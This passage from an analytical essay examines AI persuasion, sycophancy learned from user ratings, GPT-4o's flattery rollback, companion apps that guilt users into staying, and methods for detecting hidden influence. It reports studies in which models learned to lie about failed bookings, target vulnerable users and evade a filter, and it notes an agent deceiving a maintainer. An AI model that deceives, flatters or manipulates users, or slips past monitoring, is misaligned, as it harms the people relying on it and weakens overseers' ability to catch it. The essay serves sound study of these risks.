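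The midterms also show how much besides AI messages influences voters. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that campaigns, mostly Republican, spent more than $187 million on nearly 300 advertisements made with AI. But discontent with the Republican Party was widespread, and the party lost heavily. Some scenes were so absurd that voters may have seen the advertisements as manipulative.

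This explanation fits elections much better than private decisions, since nobody campaigns against the fund that a financial chatbot recommends. Competition may also decline, even if AI becomes no more capable, if people start getting their news, advice and second opinions from the same assistant. Control of the medium mattered in Germany, where radio helped the Nazis only once they controlled it.

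A more capable persuader would have an advantage over weaker ones because it could anticipate their arguments and answer them in advance. But if several rivals had equally capable systems, their influence might largely cancel out. Competing messages would therefore protect people from a superintelligence only if there were other superintelligences with really different goals.

### Lack of use

Perhaps AI persuasion has had little effect because few people have seriously tried it. Katie Harbath, a political consultant who used to work at Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns were "still very much in the experimental stage" with AI texting. Spending on AI advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024, but the money went to altered photographs and invented scenes rather than the kind of conversations that persuade people in experiments.

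Foreign governments have also used AI, with little apparent effect. CNA reports that one Iranian campaign published about 100 articles under false names, mostly about relations with the United States rather than the election. Three groups of accounts linked to China got most of their attention from one another. These operations had the tools and the motive, so lack of use can't fully explain the limited results. However, they mostly published posts and articles, and never talked to voters individually.

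Kalla's experiment is a better test because it used a chatbot to try to persuade people over eight weeks. The attempt had little effect. The experiment did not test a determined attempt, in which the persuader chooses when to try, raises the subject itself and learns what works from thousands of earlier conversations.

Of the possible explanations for the absence of effects in 2026, a more capable system would most weaken the one that hardly anyone was trying. Better systems are easier to deploy, and campaigns copy whatever appears to win. An AI with its own goals would not need a campaign to deploy it. If this explanation is correct, we can infer little about such a system from the absence of effects.

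### Poor measurement

Election results are a poor way to detect persuasion. In Texas, Ken Paxton's campaign released an AI-generated video of his opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible, and Talarico won. The video may have had no effect, or it may have reduced his winning margin by two points. The result can't show which, because there was no comparable election without the video. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that some attempts to influence the midterms may have gone unnoticed and might be discovered only much later.

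Ordinary use of chatbots gives few clues either. In the Rutgers study, users objected to the answers in only 1.6% of conversations about politics, law and government, and asked for supporting evidence in 0.22%. These low rates could mean users believe almost everything, but a person who doubts an answer can close the window without objecting, and many of the answers were presumably right.

Researchers might instead be measuring persuasion badly in the laboratory, since a participant who moves an opinion slider by ten points may not act differently the next day. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) is evidence against this, because its experiments found sizable effects on political behaviour as well as on stated opinions. The donations to Save the Children are also evidence against it, though Linch notes that they were small.

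Poor measurement can explain why nobody sees AI persuasion in election results, and why nobody remarked on the Zurich bots until their makers disclosed them. It doesn't explain Kalla's finding, because that came from directly comparing randomly assigned groups.

A more capable system's influence would be harder to see from outside, because the system could vary its methods, evade spam filters and avoid people likely to complain. An experiment like Kalla's could still measure the effect without detecting individual attempts at influence, provided the system didn't recognise the experiment and behave better than usual.

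## Chatbots that people grow attached to

A chatbot can influence someone who is fond of it without making an argument. Cowen predicted that chatbots would win affection much as dogs did, and this has partly happened. Developers have trained chatbots on users' approval, which made at least one of them extremely flattering. Some users grieved when the company withdrew it. These users generally knew that they were fond of a machine, but people seem to be much worse at noticing how a chatbot's flattery affects their judgement.

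### How approval turns into flattery

A company first trains a language model to predict text, then adjusts it using people's judgements of its replies. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who's in Charge?* that companies commonly train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which replies people will like. The company then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that the preference model scores higher. Companies now also use training material based on written principles, but people's ratings are still central.

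Someone might give a reply a thumbs-up because it fixed their spreadsheet, or because the chatbot agreed that their sister was being unreasonable. The rating doesn't record the reason, so training on ratings can make both kinds of reply more common.

Even a slight preference for flattery adds up. Suppose people ask a chatbot whether they were right in a quarrel, and at first it takes their side half the time. They approve of 80% of the replies that take their side and 70% of the others. If the company trains each new version to imitate only the replies that users approved, the odds that the chatbot takes the user's side grow by the same factor every time:

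odds after n rounds = starting odds × (0.80 / 0.70)ⁿ.

The chatbot takes the user's side 53% of the time after one round, a change hardly anyone would notice, and 79% of the time after ten, even though nobody at the company wanted it to flatter users. Real training is more complicated, and other goals, such as accuracy, can limit flattery.

A company can end up rewarding a chatbot for making people dependent if it measures how long they stay. In 2023 researchers at Chai, which makes an app for chatting with AI characters, reported that they had trained a model to predict which replies would keep people talking, so the company didn't have to work this out itself. Choosing replies this way made conversations up to 70% longer and increased user retention by more than 30%.

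### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this process could go. They had a small language model talk to users simulated by other AI models, which approved or disapproved of its replies. They then trained the model on that feedback and repeated the cycle several times.

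The model soon learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, because users who heard about the error gave worse ratings. Sometimes it tried to discourage the user from going instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence.

The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2% of the users rewarded this encouragement. These users' descriptions included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to identify them and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, it scored about the same as before training.

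Attempts to prevent this had limited success. Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety data, which made up as much as three quarters of the training data, but the model still encouraged harmful behaviour. They also had a second AI filter out harmful conversations. The filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking at all, which is harder to catch.

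The users were all simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how many such users exist. It does suggest that a company could harm them without seeing anything wrong in its averages.

At about the same time as Williams's team, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training on real people's judgements made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. In 2026 Sharma and colleagues reported a more reassuring result with a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to make it take over a user's judgement. Selecting the replies that the preference model scored highest barely changed how often this happened, so the preference model didn't encourage the behaviour but did little to discourage it.

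### GPT-4o: withdrawn, mourned and retired

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). In one widely shared screenshot, it praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick as a joke gift.

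OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT-4o update on 28 April 2025. It had meant to make the model's personality more intuitive, but wrote the next day in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and it named emotional over-reliance as a risk.

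OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seemed to have weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small group of users had tried the update and liked it, and OpenAI followed the users' judgement.

This is the best real example of flattery that grew from users' approval without anyone intending it. Many people noticed, but the change was sudden and went much too far. A model that became a little more agreeable every month might have drawn few complaints.

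OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Some users protested that they had lost a friend or a partner. In an online question session, one told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Others had built their work around the old model or preferred its writing. Within about a day, Altman said that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. He later wrote that people's attachment to particular AI models felt different from and stronger than their attachment to earlier technology.

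OpenAI ended the reprieve after six months, retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and it kept to its decision despite further protests. With hundreds of millions of users on the service, 0.1% could still mean several hundred thousand people, and users who didn't pay couldn't choose the model anyway.

We can't tell from the protests how common such attachment was, because people who didn't care had no reason to post. It is also unclear how much flattery contributed to it. Months before the August protests, OpenAI had replaced its April update with a version it considered more balanced, so the protesters were not missing that update. They may have loved the model for its warmth, its familiarity or its help through a bad year.

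### Advice that takes your side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often chatbots flatter people and what the flattery does. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

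In one experiment, 800 Americans talked to a chatbot about a quarrel from their own lives. The researchers had told one version to treat the person's behaviour as justified and another to treat it as unjustified. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. Yet they rated its answers higher in quality, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

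In Cheng and colleagues' experiments with imaginary quarrels, participants wrote to the other person involved. Of those who had read a critical reply from the chatbot, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect of flattery, because the other chatbot told people they were wrong. Part of the gap may come from that criticism making people more apologetic. The researchers didn't test a neutral version, and they note that people often took neutral replies as approval.

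People seem to have had trouble recognising the flattery. In a preprint of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. In another experiment, people who believed an AI had written a reply trusted it less than those who believed a person had, but the reply affected their judgement just as much. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, though, and anyone who had read both kinds about the same quarrel would have known that at least one wasn't objective.

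### Saying goodbye to a companion

Companion apps offer an AI friend, partner or fictional character. Most earn money from subscriptions, extras or advertising, so they gain when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when users try to leave. Across three sets of chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, and more often in long ones, so an app can often tell when someone is about to leave.

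The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations with each of six popular apps, ending each conversation with a goodbye. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were attempts to keep the user from leaving, for example through guilt or a hint of something interesting to come. The rates ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support mental health, gave no such replies.

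It isn't clear that anyone intended these replies. A company may have instructed its characters to give them, training may have favoured them, or the models may have been imitating clingy lovers in fiction. Chai had trained its models for longer conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of the five, so rewarding engagement doesn't always produce such replies.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six randomly chosen replies. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

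| Reply to the goodbye | Time people stayed (seconds) | Messages they sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

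The chatbot's promise of one more thing kept people in the conversation longest, and it didn't make readers more eager to quit the app. Readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, so they apparently noticed the manipulation and didn't much mind. But being asked about manipulation may have made them look for it, and people in the middle of a conversation may be less alert.

People stayed because the hint made them curious or because some of the other replies made them angry enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves more. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, as if it would be rude to leave a chatbot abruptly.

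These people had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and even the most effective reply kept them in the chat for less than two minutes. In another experiment, the same reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation. Its effect evidently doesn't depend on attachment, and nobody has shown how much stronger such replies would be after a year of use.

### Company that helps

Attachment to a chatbot can also do people good. In earlier experiments, De Freitas and other colleagues found that people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. These conversations helped about as much as talking to another person and more than watching online videos, mainly because people felt heard.

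Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave 106 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder access to Therabot, a therapy chatbot, and put another 104 on a waiting list. The people with the chatbot improved more over the next few weeks. They rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist.

A trial of ordinary chatbot use was less encouraging. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. The people who used it most ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

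These findings are consistent with one another. A chatbot could make someone's evening less lonely and still, over several years, replace the friends she would otherwise have phoned. Trials that last a few weeks are too short to show whether this happens. A person isn't being fooled if she talks to a chatbot because it cheers her up and knows that this is why.

### What 1.5 million conversations show

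Sharma and colleagues used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that took place on Anthropic's Claude.ai during one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. In about one in 2,100, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. In about one in 5,600, there were signs that the user had acted against their own values on Claude's advice.

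These rates are low, but chatbots have many conversations. Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million a day, about 76,000 would carry a severe risk of distorted beliefs. The risks were also more common in personal conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

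The trouble came more often from Claude agreeing too strongly with what people already believed than from Claude making things up, which was rarely the cause. A person might say he suspected his colleagues of spying on him, ask whether he was crazy, and be told emphatically that his suspicion was right. He might then return with a larger suspicion. Users who treated Claude as an authority or were strongly attached to it were more likely to show signs of actual harm, though this doesn't prove that the attachment caused it.

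The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with at least a moderate risk got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Conversations in which people had acted against their values got a thumbs-up less often than average.

The evidence of what these users thought afterwards comes from people who returned to the same conversation and complained, since nobody asked users for a second rating months later. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and immediately regretted it; a typical comment was "it wasn't me".

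The method partly explains the difference in ratings. The classifier relied heavily on expressions of regret to identify harmful actions, and people who regret taking advice seldom give it a thumbs-up. It identified false beliefs partly from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users. Even so, someone who thanks a chatbot for uncovering an imaginary conspiracy clearly hasn't noticed that the belief is false.

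The true rates could be higher, because most people who regret following advice probably don't go back to tell the chatbot. Claude may also have misjudged some conversations, although its assessments were usually close to those of human judges. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it could not track gradual changes in a person over a year. Among conversations that users rated, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the people who left ratings had changed.

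### "Parasitic" AI characters

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a widely read post from September 2025, Lopez described a stranger form of attachment. She found people posting messages online on behalf of characters that had emerged in their chatbots, often with mystical talk of spirals and awakening. Some posts contained text meant to bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up by another writer, calls these texts seeds and spores.

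Selection could produce such characters without any plan. A character that gets its user to post about it can spread to other people, while one that stays in a private conversation disappears when the conversation ends. After many rounds of copying, the surviving characters would tend to be good at getting people to post.

Lopez's account is observational and has no control group. She looked for people who were already posting these messages, as did CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, which searched through hundreds of Reddit accounts or more. Lopez thought that heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism made people more susceptible. To know that, she would have needed to compare them with similar people who had the same kind of conversation and then got on with their lives. The posts also can't show whether the user or the chatbot was leading, since some people may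 have asked for a mystical companion and got one.

*Persona Parasitology* more usefully asks what the comparison with parasites would predict. For instance, it predicts that characters that spread through public posts will urge their users to post, and that characters that survive only in private chats will urge them to come back. If researchers found no such difference, "parasitic" would be little more than a label.

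### What people recognise in themselves

Lopez began her post with an offer to people who realised that their relationship with an AI was unhealthy but still cared about its character. If they sent her the details, she would preserve it. So she expected some people to recognise their attachment. The GPT-4o protesters also knew how they felt, even if they couldn't have said how much of that feeling came from the model's training on users' approval.

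People recognise some kinds of dependence too. In Sharma and colleagues' data, users told Claude that nobody else understood them, or worried about reaching their message limit. But researchers find dependent users largely by looking for remarks like these, so they would miss anyone who hasn't noticed their own dependence. Someone who runs every difficult email past a chatbot may think of it as a tool and not realise how much she relies on it until the service goes down.

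Flattery is the hardest of these to recognise, because to the person being flattered it feels like being right. A woman who knows she is fond of a chatbot can take its compliments less seriously, but that is harder when it tells her in a measured tone that she handled a quarrel with her sister well, and she already thought so. She could test its answer by starting a new conversation and describing the quarrel as her sister would. If the chatbot sides with the sister too, its first answer was little evidence that she had handled the quarrel well.

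## How influence that nobody feels can be detected

A person can test whether a chatbot is flattering her, but only if she suspects that it might be. Few people question advice that feels right, and even people who try to report honestly what influenced them are often wrong. Comparison with a control group can reveal an effect that no participant felt, but this requires many people, a group that was not exposed to the influence, and someone who thinks to look for the effect.

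### What people say influenced them

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

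In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Those who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the word pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. When the students explained their answers, they almost never mentioned the word pairs and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

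People also reported being influenced by things that had no effect on them. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside, and 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. Their ratings were no lower than those of students who had watched without the noise. A survey that asks people whether an AI influenced them can therefore produce false alarms as well as miss real effects.

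Nisbett and Wilson argue that people don't observe the causes of their decisions. People work out what would plausibly cause such a decision, much as an outsider would, and they are right when the real cause is obvious. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have sounded silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that not knowing what caused a decision process is different from being unable to observe the process. That is a fair point about introspection, but someone who wants to know whether she has been manipulated needs to know about the cause.

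Newer research has found introspection to be more accurate. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between homes or between films that differed in nine features. The participants then said how much each feature had influenced them, and the researchers estimated its actual influence from their choices. The average correlation between the reported and estimated influence was 0.57 for films and at least 0.80 for homes, where 1 would be perfect agreement. People also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen every choice they made.

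People did less well when the influence was a known bias, such as the pull of an initial number on a later estimate. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, tested 727 people on 11 biases. People's reports of how strongly a bias had affected them had a correlation of between 0.3 and 0.45 with its actual effect. This shows some awareness, but the reports accounted for only about 9% to 20% of the variation in the actual effect.

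So people often know which features of a house or film they cared about, but they may not know why they cared. The parents who bought the SUV could say quite accurately that they chose it for safety, without knowing that safety had come to matter more to them because the assistant kept mentioning crash protection.

### Reasons for choices that people never made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested introspection with a card trick. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter secretly handed over the other photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. People pointed out only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting everything they said afterwards. Some explained their choice by a feature found only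 in the face they had rejected. The researchers called this "choice blindness".

During Sweden's 2010 election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues asked voters 12 questions on which the left- and right-wing coalitions disagreed, then secretly replaced some of their answers with opposing ones (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). When asked to justify the altered answers, participants corrected only 22% of them, and only one person suspected a trick. 92% accepted a total score that put them on the opposite side from the one they had started on. On a 100-point scale, their voting intentions moved an average of 16 points towards the false score, compared with 2 points towards the true score in a control group.

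The effect on votes did not appear in Argentina. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the experiment with 56 people on the streets of Buenos Aires and about 3,100 online, shortly before a presidential election. Many participants again accepted altered answers, though fewer than in Sweden. None of the street participants who had a preferred candidate changed their mind. Some street participants said afterwards that their feelings about the other party were too strong, or that the questions had missed what they cared about. Online, 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

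The strongest challenge to choice blindness is that people may notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), showed 64 people pictures on a screen instead of using a card trick, and swapped eight of each person's choices. They asked participants afterwards to identify the swaps. They also measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised.

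| Experiment | Swaps or altered answers reported at the time | Reported at the time or afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, with a card trick (Johansson and colleagues) | 13% | 26% at most |
| Political answers in Sweden (Hall and colleagues) | 22% | – |
| Political answers on the street in Argentina (Rieznik and colleagues) | 40% | – |
| Political answers online in Argentina (Rieznik and colleagues) | 45% | – |
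| Colour photographs on a screen (Grassi and colleagues) | 56% | 92% |
| Faces on a screen (Grassi and colleagues) | 60% | 72% |

People's pupils widened even for swaps they didn't report at the time. Several said they had assumed the wrong picture was part of the experiment, or that they had pressed the wrong key. The number of swaps explains part of the difference from the earlier studies, since people grow suspicious after the first few. In the photograph experiment, only 24% of participants reported the first swap when it happened, although 76% identified it later. Some of them may have inferred the swap afterwards because they remembered which picture they preferred. But most participants mentioned the swaps before the researchers revealed them.

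Choice blindness is therefore probably much weaker than the first experiment suggested, though it doesn't seem to disappear. Even in the experiment with faces on a screen, about a quarter of the swaps were never reported. An unnoticed swap can also alter what people remember. *Self-delivered misinformation* (2017) found that when people missed a change to one of their answers, they later remembered the answer as closer to the altered version than to their original 68% of the time. They changed only 19% of their unaltered answers.

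People may notice something odd and politely carry on, so counting complaints will overestimate how much influence is hidden. Asking people afterwards whether they noticed anything may underestimate it, because the question itself gives them the idea that something was odd.

### One word in a thousand

Comparing groups avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on what people say about themselves. For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed which posts 689,003 users saw. For some users, it hid a share of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others, a share of those that contained negative words. For control groups, it hid a similar share of posts at random. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014.

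The users who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and those who saw fewer negative posts used fewer negative words. Both effects were about 0.02 standard deviations. Nobody could feel a change that small, or spot it by reading a friend's posts. The researchers didn't ask users whether they had noticed anything, and most people learned of the experiment from the news more than two years later.

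The study caused an outcry because Facebook had relied on its general terms of use instead of asking people for their consent. The journal that published it later printed an expression of concern. The measurement was also crude, because the software counted words and could count "not happy" as positive. And people who write fewer cheerful words aren't necessarily less cheerful, since they may just think it tactless to boast about a holiday when their friends sound gloomy.

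### The order of search results

In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported much larger effects from changing the order of search results. In their main American experiment, 2,100 people used a mock search engine to research the candidates in Australia's 2010 election, whom most of them knew little about. Everyone could open the same 30 web pages. One group saw the pages that favoured Julia Gillard first, another saw those that favoured Tony Abbott first, and a control group saw a mixture.

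After the search, the number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate had grown by 37%. The researchers assigned the favoured candidate at random, so roughly half the participants would have preferred that candidate to begin with, and about 18 in every 100 participants switched to that candidate. Only 8.6% of those who saw slanted results showed signs of noticing the slant, and they moved slightly further towards the favoured candidate than the rest. In another experiment, with 2,150 undecided voters during India's 2014 election, the increase was about 11%, and fewer than 1% noticed the slant.

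Those low figures for noticing may partly reflect the wording of the question. Epstein and Robertson asked participants whether anything about the search results had bothered them, then looked for mentions of bias in the answers. Someone who noticed the slant but wasn't bothered by it would have counted as unaware. The set-up also favoured a large effect, since the participants were undecided or knew little about the candidates, and the researchers asked for their opinions straight after the search. In India, where the study took place during a real campaign, the effect was less than a third as large.

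The experiments show what a slanted search engine could do, but they don't show that a real one is slanted. Epstein later claimed that Google had shifted at least 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. He calculated that figure by applying his experimental results to search rankings he had collected, without comparing real voters who had seen those rankings with voters who hadn't.

### How many people it takes

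The smaller an effect is, the more people researchers need in order to find it. Suppose they compare two groups of n people. Even if the influence does nothing, chance will make the groups' averages differ a little, typically by about √(2/n) standard deviations. By the usual 5% standard, researchers accept a difference as real if it is at least 1.96 times that amount. For an 80% chance of clearing this bar, the true effect d has to be another 0.84 times that amount, making 2.8 in all:

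d = 2.8 × √(2/n), so n ≈ 15.7 / d².

If the researchers also know people's answers from before the experiment, they can adjust for existing differences and so need fewer people. When earlier and later answers have a correlation of r, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, they need 36% as many.

| Effect (standard deviations) | Example | People per group | With earlier answers (correlation of 0.8) |
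|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | Kalla's open persuasion | 121 | 44 |
| 0.10 | – | 1,570 | 570 |
| 0.034 | Kalla's hidden persuasion | 13,600 | 4,900 |
| 0.02 | Facebook's experiment | 39,000 | 14,000 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Kalla's groups of about 1,050 were more than large enough to detect the effect of the open conversation, but too small to reliably detect an effect like that of the hidden influence. The Facebook experiment had about 155,000 people in each group.

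An effect this small can still matter in an election. If voters are evenly split between two candidates, a shift of one percentage point is 0.02 standard deviations, the same size as Facebook's effect. If one million out of 100 million voters switch from one candidate to the other, one side loses a million votes and the other gains a million, so the gap between them changes by two points. That is more than Donald Trump's margin in the 2024 popular vote, which was about 1.5 points.

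An experiment with 1,000 people in each group has a margin of error of more than four points, so it could easily miss an influence large enough to decide an election. However, if the experiment detects no influence, there may well be none.

Very few organisations can recruit 78,000 people for a single comparison, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can do it in an afternoon, as it already does when it tests a new button. The company that built a chatbot is therefore best placed to detect its influence, but may have little reason to publish what it finds.

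### When there is nobody to compare

A comparison measures only the difference between its groups. If one group uses an assistant that moves opinions by five points and the other uses a rival product that moves them equally far in the same direction, the experiment will show no effect. This could happen without a conspiracy if companies trained their systems on similar text and ratings. Once nearly everyone used such systems, non-users would be a poor control group, because people who avoid AI differ from other people in many ways.

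Researchers can sometimes find a substitute for random assignment. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues used rain as one in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (2014). With data from millions of Facebook users, they showed that rain changed the emotional content of people's posts and of posts by their friends in cities where it was dry. Rain in one city can't directly affect people's mood in another, so the effect had presumably passed between friends. Researchers could make a similar comparison if a company released a new chatbot in some regions before others, although those regions would also differ in other ways.

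Regulators can also test the system instead of its users. They could ask the assistant the couple's question about cars a thousand times, changing only which car earns the commission. If the recommendations change with the commission, the assistant is slanted, and regulators can show this without finding people who haven't used it. But the test wouldn't measure how much the slant influences people. It is also harder to run on questions such as how to bring up a child, because people disagree about what neutral advice would be.

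Slow changes in opinion are especially hard to trace to a cause. If AI moved opinion on some subject as gradually as Americans came to support same-sex marriage, polls would look much the same as when people change their minds for ordinary reasons. To tell the difference, researchers would need a control group that stayed away from the AI for years, and few people would agree to that.

Researchers also have to guess what the influence might be. A study that measures opinions about taxes will miss a chatbot that makes people trust their doctors less. Researchers could measure 100 opinions at once, but they would then need the same correction for multiple comparisons as the study of dogs' eyebrows, and about 2.4 times as many people. Even in a large study, they can miss an influence if they compare only averages. A chatbot that pushed everyone further towards the side they already favoured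 could leave the average unchanged, so researchers would also have to check whether opinions had spread apart.

### Hidden from whom?

No evidence could count for or against the claim that a sufficiently capable AI could influence people without leaving any trace. If a study found an influence, someone defending the claim could say the AI wasn't capable enough, and if it found none, they could say the AI hid it perfectly. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a claim compatible with every possible observation isn't scientific. It might still be true, but someone could make the same claim about advertisers or a secret society.

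The claim becomes testable once it names the people from whom the influence is hidden.

| Who supposedly can't detect it | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|
| The target | People who met the influence identify it more often than people who didn't |
| Someone reading the conversations | Reviewers can tell slanted conversations from neutral ones better than by guessing |
| Researchers with a control group | A large enough experiment finds a difference between the groups |

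An observer with a better view can confirm that an influence was hidden from someone else. In Anthropic's experiment, coin flips showed how closely analysts had followed their agents, whatever the analysts believed. The UK AI Security Institute found that a software maintainer who had refused an AI agent's request had been deceived.

Confirming the claim about researchers would require a different kind of evidence, such as a company's internal records or a confession. We only know about the cases of hidden influence that somebody eventually discovered, so we can't infer from them how many others there are.

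A study that finds no effect still limits how large the influence could have been. With 39,000 people in each group, researchers would probably have detected a one-point change in votes, so any hidden influence they missed was probably smaller than that, unless the comparison was flawed.

This counts against the boldest claim about superintelligence, that its influence could be both very strong and undetectable. A strong influence changes what people believe or do, so the people it reached should differ from similar people it didn't reach. If an AI moved votes by ten percentage points, comparing about 400 people it reached with about 400 it didn't would reveal the shift. Researchers could miss such an influence if they had no unexposed people to compare, measured the wrong thing or never looked. People can address each of these problems while they still have AI systems they can compare.

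## Where the analogies hold and where they fail

Nobody can yet compare people who have interacted with a superintelligence to people who haven't, so the argument depends on how closely pets, babies, toddlers and human persuaders resemble such a system, and on which resemblances matter.

### What an argument from analogy has to show

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid thought it reasonable to suppose that the other planets might have inhabitants, because they orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does, and several of them have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives this as an example of an analogy with very weak support. A longer list of such similarities would hardly have strengthened Reid's argument, because turning on an axis doesn't give a planet air or water.

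A closer resemblance can even weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps they could live on Mars. Mars is colder today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica but less likely to support life.

The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed judging an analogy by two tests instead of by counting similarities. The shared features must be clearly connected to the result in the familiar case, and there must be no known difference in the new case that would break that connection. Mary Hesse had earlier required the connection to be causal. The encyclopedia calls this too strict, because Benjamin Franklin predicted that metal points would attract lightning simply from the many properties lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory. But Franklin could check his prediction by experiment. When no experiment is possible, it is reasonable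 to require a causal connection.

We need to know how much of adults' success in outwitting toddlers comes from being cleverer before we conclude that a superintelligence could outwit adults in the same way.

### Barnett's complaint

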